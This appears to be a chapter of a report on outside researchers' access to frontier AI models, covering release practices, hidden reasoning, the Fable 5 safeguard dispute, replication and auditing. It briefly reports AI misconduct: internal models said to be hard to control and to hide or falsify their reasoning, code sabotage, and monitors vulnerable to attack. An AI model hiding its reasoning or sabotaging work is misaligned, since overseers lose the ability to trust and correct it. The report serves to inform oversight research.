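| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples, on the company's machines | GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023 |
| Base model | Study the text predictor as it was before post-training | GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Open weights | Run the model themselves, look inside it and keep it | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights with data and code | Trace a behaviour back to the training, or repeat the training | OLMo 3 |

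Token probabilities may look like a technical detail, but they can save a researcher an enormous amount of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question 1% of the time. With a plain API, a researcher has to ask the question over and over and count the answers. The number of attempts needed for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points is

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.001^2} = 9{,}900$$

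If the API returns token probabilities, one request is enough, provided "yes" is among the tokens it lists.

The rungs don't always come in this order. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo without selling them its base model, and in August 2025 it released the weights of its gpt-oss models without the base versions. It is best to record a yes or no for every rung and use the highest yes as the headline.

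Each model's entry should have one headline for the general public's access and another for that of the best-placed outsiders, because some partners and a few named evaluators get access that ordinary customers can't buy. The entry should also give the exact version, the date, the price, the countries covered, how long the company keeps users' data, and any blocked topics or forbidden uses. Each change gets a new dated line, as in the record of architecture and training.

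To compare labs, a researcher should code each lab's access level by the most capable model it has released. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in the same week that it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, only through ChatGPT and the API. Coding OpenAI by its most open model would put it near the top of the ladder, but that position would not reflect access to GPT-5.

### From GPT-2 to hidden reasoning

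OpenAI restricted a language model on safety grounds as early as February 2019. It announced GPT-2 in four sizes but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI released the two middle sizes in May and August, and shared larger versions with some research partners. In November it published the full model's weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it withheld the training data and training code.

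OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered the model through an API, at first only to people it accepted from a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. The company explained that sales would help pay for its research and that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. It could also cut off a customer who misused the API, whereas it could never take back published weights.

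Early GPT-3 customers had access that OpenAI later withheld for its flagship models. They could use the base model and see token probabilities, and from 2021 they could also fine-tune the model. OpenAI never sold general access to the base version of GPT-4. Its chat API launched in March 2023 without token probabilities, which OpenAI added only that December. Researchers used these probabilities, combined with a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, to find the internal width of production models. OpenAI and Google restricted the combination to keep such facts private.

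A company can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, three days' notice and recommended its newer chat models. Academics had based many studies on Codex, and after they complained, OpenAI kept it available through its programme for researchers. OpenAI gave six months' notice before it shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, saying it wanted to use its computing capacity better. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring back a retired model, but the promise doesn't give outsiders access to one.

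Since late 2024, companies have also hidden part of what their models write. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which wrote a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before its answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable. It didn't want to show users the unpolished reasoning, and it cited competitive advantage as another reason for hiding it. The o1 models also launched without token probabilities.

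DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025 and showed R1's reasoning in full. Google and Anthropic also showed their models' raw reasoning at first, but in May 2025 Google replaced it with summaries in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic began summarising Claude 4's reasoning when it was long.

Anthropic now also blocks attempts to get around the summaries. Its developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says its newer models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer, for instance in a section labelled as a scratchpad. The customer pays for the refused request, and Anthropic doesn't recommend another model to try. Many ordinary experiments use prompts like this, so researchers may have to rewrite their prompts. Users can still ask for a short explanation of an answer, but one written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer.

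Anthropic's reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's capabilities this way, and that the copies could reach the public without safeguards.

Meta was the main American lab to release the weights of its flagship models, but it changed course after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. It offered the model in the Meta AI app and through an API for selected partners, and said it hoped to open up later versions.

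### Release types by year

Stanford HAI also sorts notable models by how developers released them. In 2025, developers offered 45 of the 95 models (47%) through an API, the most common method. Open weights without restrictions came second. The rest had open weights with limits on use, were available only through a hosted service, had no public release, or had an unknown status. API-only releases have increased steadily since 2020.

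The yearly totals, which are the denominators for any share of this kind, have moved a lot:

| Year | Notable models | Year | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 33 | 2020 | 50 |
| 2015 | 29 | 2021 | 78 |
| 2016 | 49 | 2022 | 91 |
| 2017 | 55 | 2023 | 119 |
| 2018 | 37 | 2024 | 98 |
| 2019 | 68 | 2025 | 95 |

If developers had released 45 models by API in both 2023 and 2025, the API share would still have risen from 38% to 47%, because the total number of models fell. Both the count and the share are therefore worth recording.

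Like the training-code series, the API figure depends heavily on a few companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI made 43 of the 95 models and probably account for most of the API releases, so the figure is better evidence of how the biggest closed labs release models than of how the field as a whole does.

Stanford HAI's categories are also much coarser than the ladder. "API access" would cover both the original GPT-3, with its base model and token probabilities, and Claude Fable 5, with blocked topics and summarised reasoning. A lab can therefore remove several kinds of access without changing a model's category. "Unreleased" covers both models that only the developer can use and models that selected partners can use too. Stanford HAI defines "hosted access" as using computing resources that someone else provides remotely, which on its own would also describe an API.

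### Models the public can't use

The most capable models increasingly start on the bottom two rungs, and some may stay there. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to cyber defenders and companies that run critical software infrastructure, under its Project Glasswing programme. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

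Anthropic's staff had the model well before its partners did. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the company used it internally for at least six weeks before the announcement, so that use must have begun by about 24 February. The public first got a model of this class, Fable 5, on 9 June, at least 15 weeks after Anthropic's own staff. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months.

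Since then Anthropic has released each model of this class in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Anthropic did the same with version 5.1 in September. An access record therefore needs a separate entry for each form, even though the weights are the same.

Biologists have had less access than most customers. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic announced looser limits but kept sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It said this was because the knowledge needed for useful work in these fields could also help someone make a weapon. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, life scientists and security teams could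 apply for adjusted safeguards.

Some models might never become public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations in November with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said that the models have become difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and that some show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading versions of it. Employees disagree about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some want to stop training new ones.

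An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show how common their view is among thousands of employees. But stronger unreleased models clearly exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another such model helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

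Some people Mills interviewed would like the companies to keep their most capable models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. An access record based on released models would miss most of this change, so it should also list internal models that a company has confirmed exist, with the date internal use began if known. Regulators may know more. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all cover risks from internal use, and they propose one standard report that would satisfy all three. They would send some details, such as signs of insider threats, only to regulators.

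### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

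Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post about the system card, describes the methods as altering the request and steering the model. Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph of the card. The wording has since changed, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, a post by the software developer Willison, preserves the original, which listed three examples of affected work: pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

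Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. In a statement reprinted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that it hid the limits because visible safeguards take longer to make robust, since users can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden limits could target a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic launch sooner with few false positives.

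Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow.

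Howard objects to the policy's aim as well as its secrecy. Slowing everyone else down makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows and they can't switch to another company's model. They often could, so the policy probably did little to slow frontier development. The LessWrong post defends the aim, saying that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors even if its motives are partly commercial, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* makes a similar distinction, accepting the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent, if frustrating.

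For outside evaluators, the secrecy was the bigger problem. An evaluator who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back. Suppose Fable 5 could solve half the tasks in a test of AI research skill, but the hidden limits affected a fifth of the tasks and made it fail all of those. It would score 40%, and the evaluator could not correct the figure. With visible refusals, the evaluator could at least count the blocked tasks separately. Such errors would be serious because evaluators use such tests to judge whether AI could speed up its own development.

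Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But this doesn't measure the effect on the people who do this kind of work. If those people sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits could have affected about 30% of their requests.

Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, the day after launch. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. The changelog Anthropic added to the system card on 11 June records that it replaced the description of the hidden safeguards with one of a visible switch to an Opus model. The revised card still discusses what the original safeguards might have meant for the model's welfare, under a heading that calls them "competitive use safeguards".

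The restriction remained in place months later. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, still lists a narrow set of tasks in frontier language-model development. Its examples no longer include pretraining pipelines but do include writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Both the earlier list and this one give only examples, so the rule itself may not have changed.

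In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model by default, and the user sees which model answered. Through the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a substitute model, and the response gives the category as "frontier_llm". Anthropic warns developers that harmless machine learning work can also trigger this category. It charges for these refusals even when the model has written nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Its description of Fable 5.2 mentions only the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which is weak evidence that it has lifted the limit on AI development for the newer model.

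Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said that even after the reversal, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable 5 answered it normally the next day.

Two days after the reversal, nobody could use Fable 5. The US government had ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found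 that every other model it tested could write the same exploit.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but said this order lacked a transparent and fair process. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, while partners abroad had to wait.

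| Date in 2026 | Public access to Fable 5 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Chat product and API | Launch, with hidden limits on AI development |
| 10–11 June | Chat product and API | Anthropic announces that it will make the limits visible |
| 12 June | None | The US government issues its order |
| 1 July | Chat product and API | Access returns, with more false positives on coding |
| 6 August | Chat product and API | Anthropic updates the biology classifier |

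A record made only on release day would contain just the first line of this table. A record of only the highest rung would include the three-week suspension but omit the other changes, including the one that caused the dispute.

### What the terms allow

Terms of use determine what users may do with the technical access the ladder describes. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. The rule has an obvious commercial purpose, but it can also leave safety researchers unsure what is allowed. For example, someone who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how one model passes its faults to another might not know whether that counts as competing.

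Open weights come with terms too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though anyone elsewhere could download the model and, with some exceptions, use it. Meta had earlier said it was holding back similar models because European regulation was unpredictable. Llama 4 belongs on the open-weights rung, with a note that the EU is excluded.

Data retention can also exclude users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on this data, but a hospital or company that must not let anyone else store its records may still be unable to use the model. Anthropic has since announced a system that would run the safety checks on data stored with the customer, and it lets eligible customers avoid retention until that system is ready.

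Cost can be a barrier for academics. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An experiment with 10,000 prompts, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, would cost $80 for input and $800 for output. Running it with ten variations of each prompt would cost $8,800. Companies can help by giving researchers free credits, but they can also choose who gets them.

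Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to make it misbehave, which can look like a breach of the terms. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore called on companies to offer a safe harbour, in which they would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and would protect them from losing their accounts. Account protection matters because a company can end a project by suspending an account, without going to court. Anthropic now invites researchers to report possible ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, but this scheme covers only one kind of flaw, while a safe harbour would cover testing in general.

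Wan and colleagues included separate indicators for researcher credits, safe harbour, and rules on model versions and retirement. The two points that OpenAI earned and Anthropic did not were for a public bug bounty and for a policy on keeping and deleting data, so Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on credits, safe harbour and retirement rules. But companies earn points on these indicators for disclosing a policy, so a company could earn the safe-harbour point with a policy on legal action that gives good-faith evaluators very little protection.

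## Testing what academic replication lost

"Replication" can mean rerunning experiments on the same model, rebuilding a method, or repeating a test whose result a lab has published, and each depends on different disclosures. When a company retires a model, nobody outside can rerun experiments on it, but other researchers may still be able to rebuild the method behind it.

| Task | What it requires | What blocks it |
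|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a study on the same model | The exact version, still available and unchanged, plus the study's own prompts and settings | Withdrawn models, unannounced changes |
| Repeating a lab's evaluation | The version the lab tested, its prompts, settings and scoring rules | Vague model names, unpublished prompts |
| Rebuilding a method or model | The architecture, data and training recipe | Undisclosed data and training methods |

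With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped disclosing details such as the model's size and training data. Researchers need those details to rebuild the model, but hardly need them to rerun an experiment on it.

### Matching a published test to a model

To repeat a lab's evaluation, a researcher has to identify the model that the lab tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this at nine companies that offer API access to their own models. Seven published safety scores, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety document.

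OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025, but the card doesn't specify whether that version produced the scores. Anthropic tested the released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. An outsider who got a lower score from the released version would therefore not have shown that Anthropic's score was wrong.

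Better labelling is feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, gives each deployment an identifier computed from its contents, so a researcher can later request that exact deployment.

Even with the right version of a model, a replicator often lacks the lab's prompts and scoring rules. Terms of service can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, but of these only Cohere mentions it explicitly in its terms. The other five ban uses that compete with the company, which may or may not cover an academic test. This is weak evidence that the terms have stopped much academic work.

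### A replication audit

To find out how often reruns fail, and why, someone has to try a lot of them. A good audit would go like this:

1. Draw a random sample from a defined set of papers, such as everything at one conference that used a language model, without first checking which papers come with code.
2. For each paper, record the model version, the test date, the prompts and the settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are).
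3. Fix a budget and a definition of success before running anything.
4. Run each experiment many times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently, and check whether the published number falls within the range of results.
5. Record every cause of failure: model withdrawn, version changed, settings unreported, prompts unpublished, code missing or broken, cost too high.

The last step matters because many papers fail for several reasons. If an auditor stops at the first problem and it is a withdrawn model, the lab is blamed for a paper that nobody could have rerun even with the model.

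Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, came close to this procedure. They examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those were fit to run. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

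The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates programs between programming languages. The paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. In 15 reruns, at about $30 each, the auditors got between about 46% and 55%. But the paper named the model only as "GPT-4", so the auditors had to choose a version, and nobody can tell how much of the drop came from that choice.

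Most of the failures were the researchers' own fault. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight did not name the model. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 papers that had looked complete, including one that relied mainly on a Codex model. The auditors could still run parts of two of these five, and the other three had other faults as well. So even if OpenAI had kept every model available, the auditors could have run at most three more of the 13 papers that failed.

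The audit has no comparison group of papers that used only open-weight models, so it can't show how much better those would have done. Its sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because the seven papers from one of the conferences were included for having earned a badge for sharing their materials. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) inspected the materials of 640 papers without rerunning them, and found persistent gaps in code, version reporting and documentation, with modest improvement in recent years.

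Withdrawal may be a bigger problem in medicine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used an AI agent to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers, then looked up past and planned retirement dates for the 50 most common models. Of the 8,931 mentions they counted in 5,242 papers, 78% were of closed commercial models. In 42% of cases, the company had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years afterwards.

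This count measures how many papers are at risk, not how many reruns have failed. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication, so readers usually had some time to rerun the work. The share was higher for some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already retired when 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared. The count also excludes papers that name their model only as "ChatGPT", which are even harder to rerun because the name doesn't identify a version.

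Open models can disappear from hosting services too. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A ninth model returned no answers. Sarkar suspects a timeout in the study's own software but can't check, because the service has withdrawn that model as well. Other researchers could in principle download open models and run them on their own machines, though the largest of the eight has 675 billion parameters.

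AI agents may soon make replication audits much less laborious. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed to replicate several papers, even though its developers were confident that the original results were sound. So a failed replication, by an agent or a person, is not enough to show that the original was wrong. Agents also cannot query a model after its developer has switched it off.

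### When a model changes under the same name

The 2023 test with prime numbers compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Replication is harder when a model changes but its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the same long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. But they used a general name, which OpenAI can point at newer versions. A researcher could guard against this kind of change by requesting a dated version.

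Some researchers report changes even in model versions that are supposed to be fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect it measured averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the software that collected or scored the answers could also have produced the zeros.

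*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model of the 4.6 generation began refusing two questions about veterinary matters between June and August. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing version. Both claims could be true if a separate safety filter changed. Whatever the cause, a replicator would get different answers.

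Continuous monitoring is better evidence than these single cases. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average over 24 readings with the average over the next 24 and flagged only jumps far outside the normal range. Monitoring one endpoint this way for a year costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

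They found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which would have had about six at the average rate for all providers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o stayed stable, but it was tested in 2025, before the failed rerun. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Downloading a model therefore protects a study from drift, but renting the same model from a hosting company may not. The method works only where the API returns token probabilities, as 23% of endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers.

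### How far research trails the frontier

Even a repeatable study may describe a model that is no longer close to the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in *Frontier Lag* (2026) using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart.

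The study, posted in May 2026 and revised in September, started from 112,303 candidate papers in OpenAlex. The researchers had an AI model pick out 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,526 papers published between March 2023 and April 2026, they could give the best model tested an ECI score. They compared the average score for each month's papers with the score of the best model publicly available that month. The gap almost tripled, from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026.

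Some of this gap opened while the papers were waiting for publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so a six-month delay between experiments and publication would account for about 6 points of the 22.46-point gap in April 2026, and a year's delay would account for about 12 or 13.

The study's sensitivity test supports this. For papers that didn't give a test date, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a delay between testing and publication. The median paper was 14.84 points behind the frontier at the time of testing if they assumed no delay, 10.45 points behind if they assumed 180 days, and 3.83 points behind if they assumed a year. Publication delay could therefore account for anywhere from a small part of the typical gap to about three-quarters of it, depending on how long the delay was. They caution against reading these figures as an exact breakdown,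 partly because the set of papers changes slightly with the assumption.

For the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessing when the tests were run, but researchers who report test dates may also take more care to choose a current model.

A constant delay can't explain why the gap grew, unless the frontier also sped up. Assuming a 180-day delay, the gap at the time of testing still widened by about 4 points a year, and it also widened under every other delay tested. Many researchers seem to have stayed with familiar models. GPT-4o was still the most common choice in papers from early 2026, nearly two years after its release.

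The study probably exaggerates the gap because it treats "ChatGPT" as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It counted 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the others wrote just "ChatGPT". When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned a model based on the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 points to 9.01. The effect on the monthly averages could be larger, because a few very old models can lower an average a lot.

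The study had no data on why researchers chose their models, so it doesn't estimate the effect of cost. In 4,014 papers, about a third of those analysed, a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. A researcher short of money might well choose the weaker model. But price is a poor explanation for the 1,148 papers from 2025 whose best model was GPT-4, because OpenAI charged six times as much for the original GPT-4's output as for GPT-4o's. Some of those researchers may have had a flat-rate ChatGPT subscription or run their experiments much earlier.

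The labs' silence about architecture and data is unlikely to be among the causes. The frontier in this study is the best model anyone could use, and people can send a model questions without knowing its parameter count.

The study also found that researchers leave out settings a replicator would need. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and in those they found:

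- 18.4% gave the date of the test.
- 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Only 2.2% did so in the abstract.
- 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any.
- 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model. This rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

Researchers have more to report as labs keep adding options, but they can still record whether reasoning was on. Omitting these details also affects people who never attempt a replication. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, so a doctor could read that AI fails at a diagnosis when the study had tested one older model with its reasoning switched off.

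### What open work let others rebuild

Undisclosed training methods are the biggest obstacle to rebuilding a model, and DeepSeek-R1 shows what partial disclosure can do. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of a simpler version, R1-Zero, along with six smaller models and code for running them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It also described the training method, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that it left out many details needed for replication.

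*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It started from a base model and used only reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, without first showing the model any worked examples. The model wrote several answers to each problem. It earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. An algorithm called GRPO then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. In its basic form, the strength of the push on answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

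$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then weights each correct answer by +1.73 and each wrong one by −0.58. A program can check answers to maths problems, so nobody has to grade them by hand, which made the method practical for small teams.

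Several teams tried to replicate R1 within months. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes three of these projects. TinyZero, from Berkeley, aimed for a low-cost version of R1-Zero, and SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested whether small models could learn the same behaviour. Hugging Face's Open-R1 tried to reproduce the whole training process and published its code and data. Open-R1's results were competitive with R1's, but one of its stages trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. Good scores from that stage alone would show that a model can copy the skill, but not that reinforcement learning produces it.

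Once a method is public, experiments on it can be cheap. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this kind of training on an open model. Its full run cost $5.44 on one rented chip, less than a fifth of what it costs to rerun the GPT-4 translation study once. The archive contains the code, settings, random seeds and all 8,124 test outputs, so anyone can retrain the models in about five and a half hours of chip time.

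The R1 projects reproduced only the later stages of training, starting from models that others had pretrained. Ai2's OLMo models cover pretraining too, with public data and code. OLMo is not a copy of any closed model, but it matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, so a non-profit could reach a leading 2025 model's scores on those tests without access to its undisclosed training methods. Researchers can also search OLMo's training data for the test questions, which outsiders can't do for R1 or Grok 4.

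### Which safety questions open models can answer

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that several independent teams should try to break every safety claim before anyone relies on it. Whether they can do this with an open model depends on the claim.

Open models are well suited to studying what a training method does. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) tests whether teaching a model to use a search engine weakens its earlier safety training. The experiment covered 16 combinations of model size, algorithm and search setup, and found declines in safety of 68 percentage points or more. Each combination had only one training run, but the results were consistent across all 16, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. An outsider could not have done this experiment with a closed model, because it requires control over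 the search training and a copy of the model from before that training began.

With OLMo, researchers can remove a type of document from the training data, retrain a small model, and see whether a harmful behaviour disappears. They can also use the saved checkpoints to find out when the behaviour first appeared.

Other questions are about one particular closed model, and only tests on that model can show how often it deceives its users, whether its filters stop a determined attacker, or whether the scores in its system card are right. An open model is also a poor substitute when the behaviour being studied appears only in models more capable than any open one, or comes from a training step the lab has kept secret.

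Findings from open models can still help researchers decide what to look for in a closed one. If training an open model to search makes it answer harmful requests, researchers can send the same requests to a commercial search assistant. A harmful answer would show that the product has the problem too. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a separate filter that an attacker might get around.

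## Testing what external auditing lost and gained

An auditor can find out whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter if the company agrees to switch the filter off. AI companies now give a few outside organisations this kind of access, and sometimes access to unreleased models, raw chains of thought and internal data. The companies usually keep some control over what these auditors publish, so the public often gets the conclusions without all the evidence.

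### What an API can't show

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model sabotages code. She gives it $n$ programming tasks through an API and finds no sabotage. The highest rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without sabotage, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day could have 1,000 acts of sabotage a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tasks without sabotage, and that result would be reassuring only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real work.

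An auditor with more access doesn't have to rely on counting. If she can read the raw chain of thought, she may find a model considering sabotage and deciding against it, which would look like a clean result through an API. If she can train the model further, she can check whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally refuses to use. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for these reasons that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They also wanted auditors to see a developer's code, documents, data and internal test results. Goyal and colleagues found that the benefit of deeper access depends on the question. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, since an auditor who sees only outputs may overestimate what a model can do.

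Testing a model can't answer some questions about the company, such as whether it would notice if one of its own AI agents misbehaved. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested this from the inside. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. Customers never see these systems, so they couldn't have found the vulnerabilities through an API.

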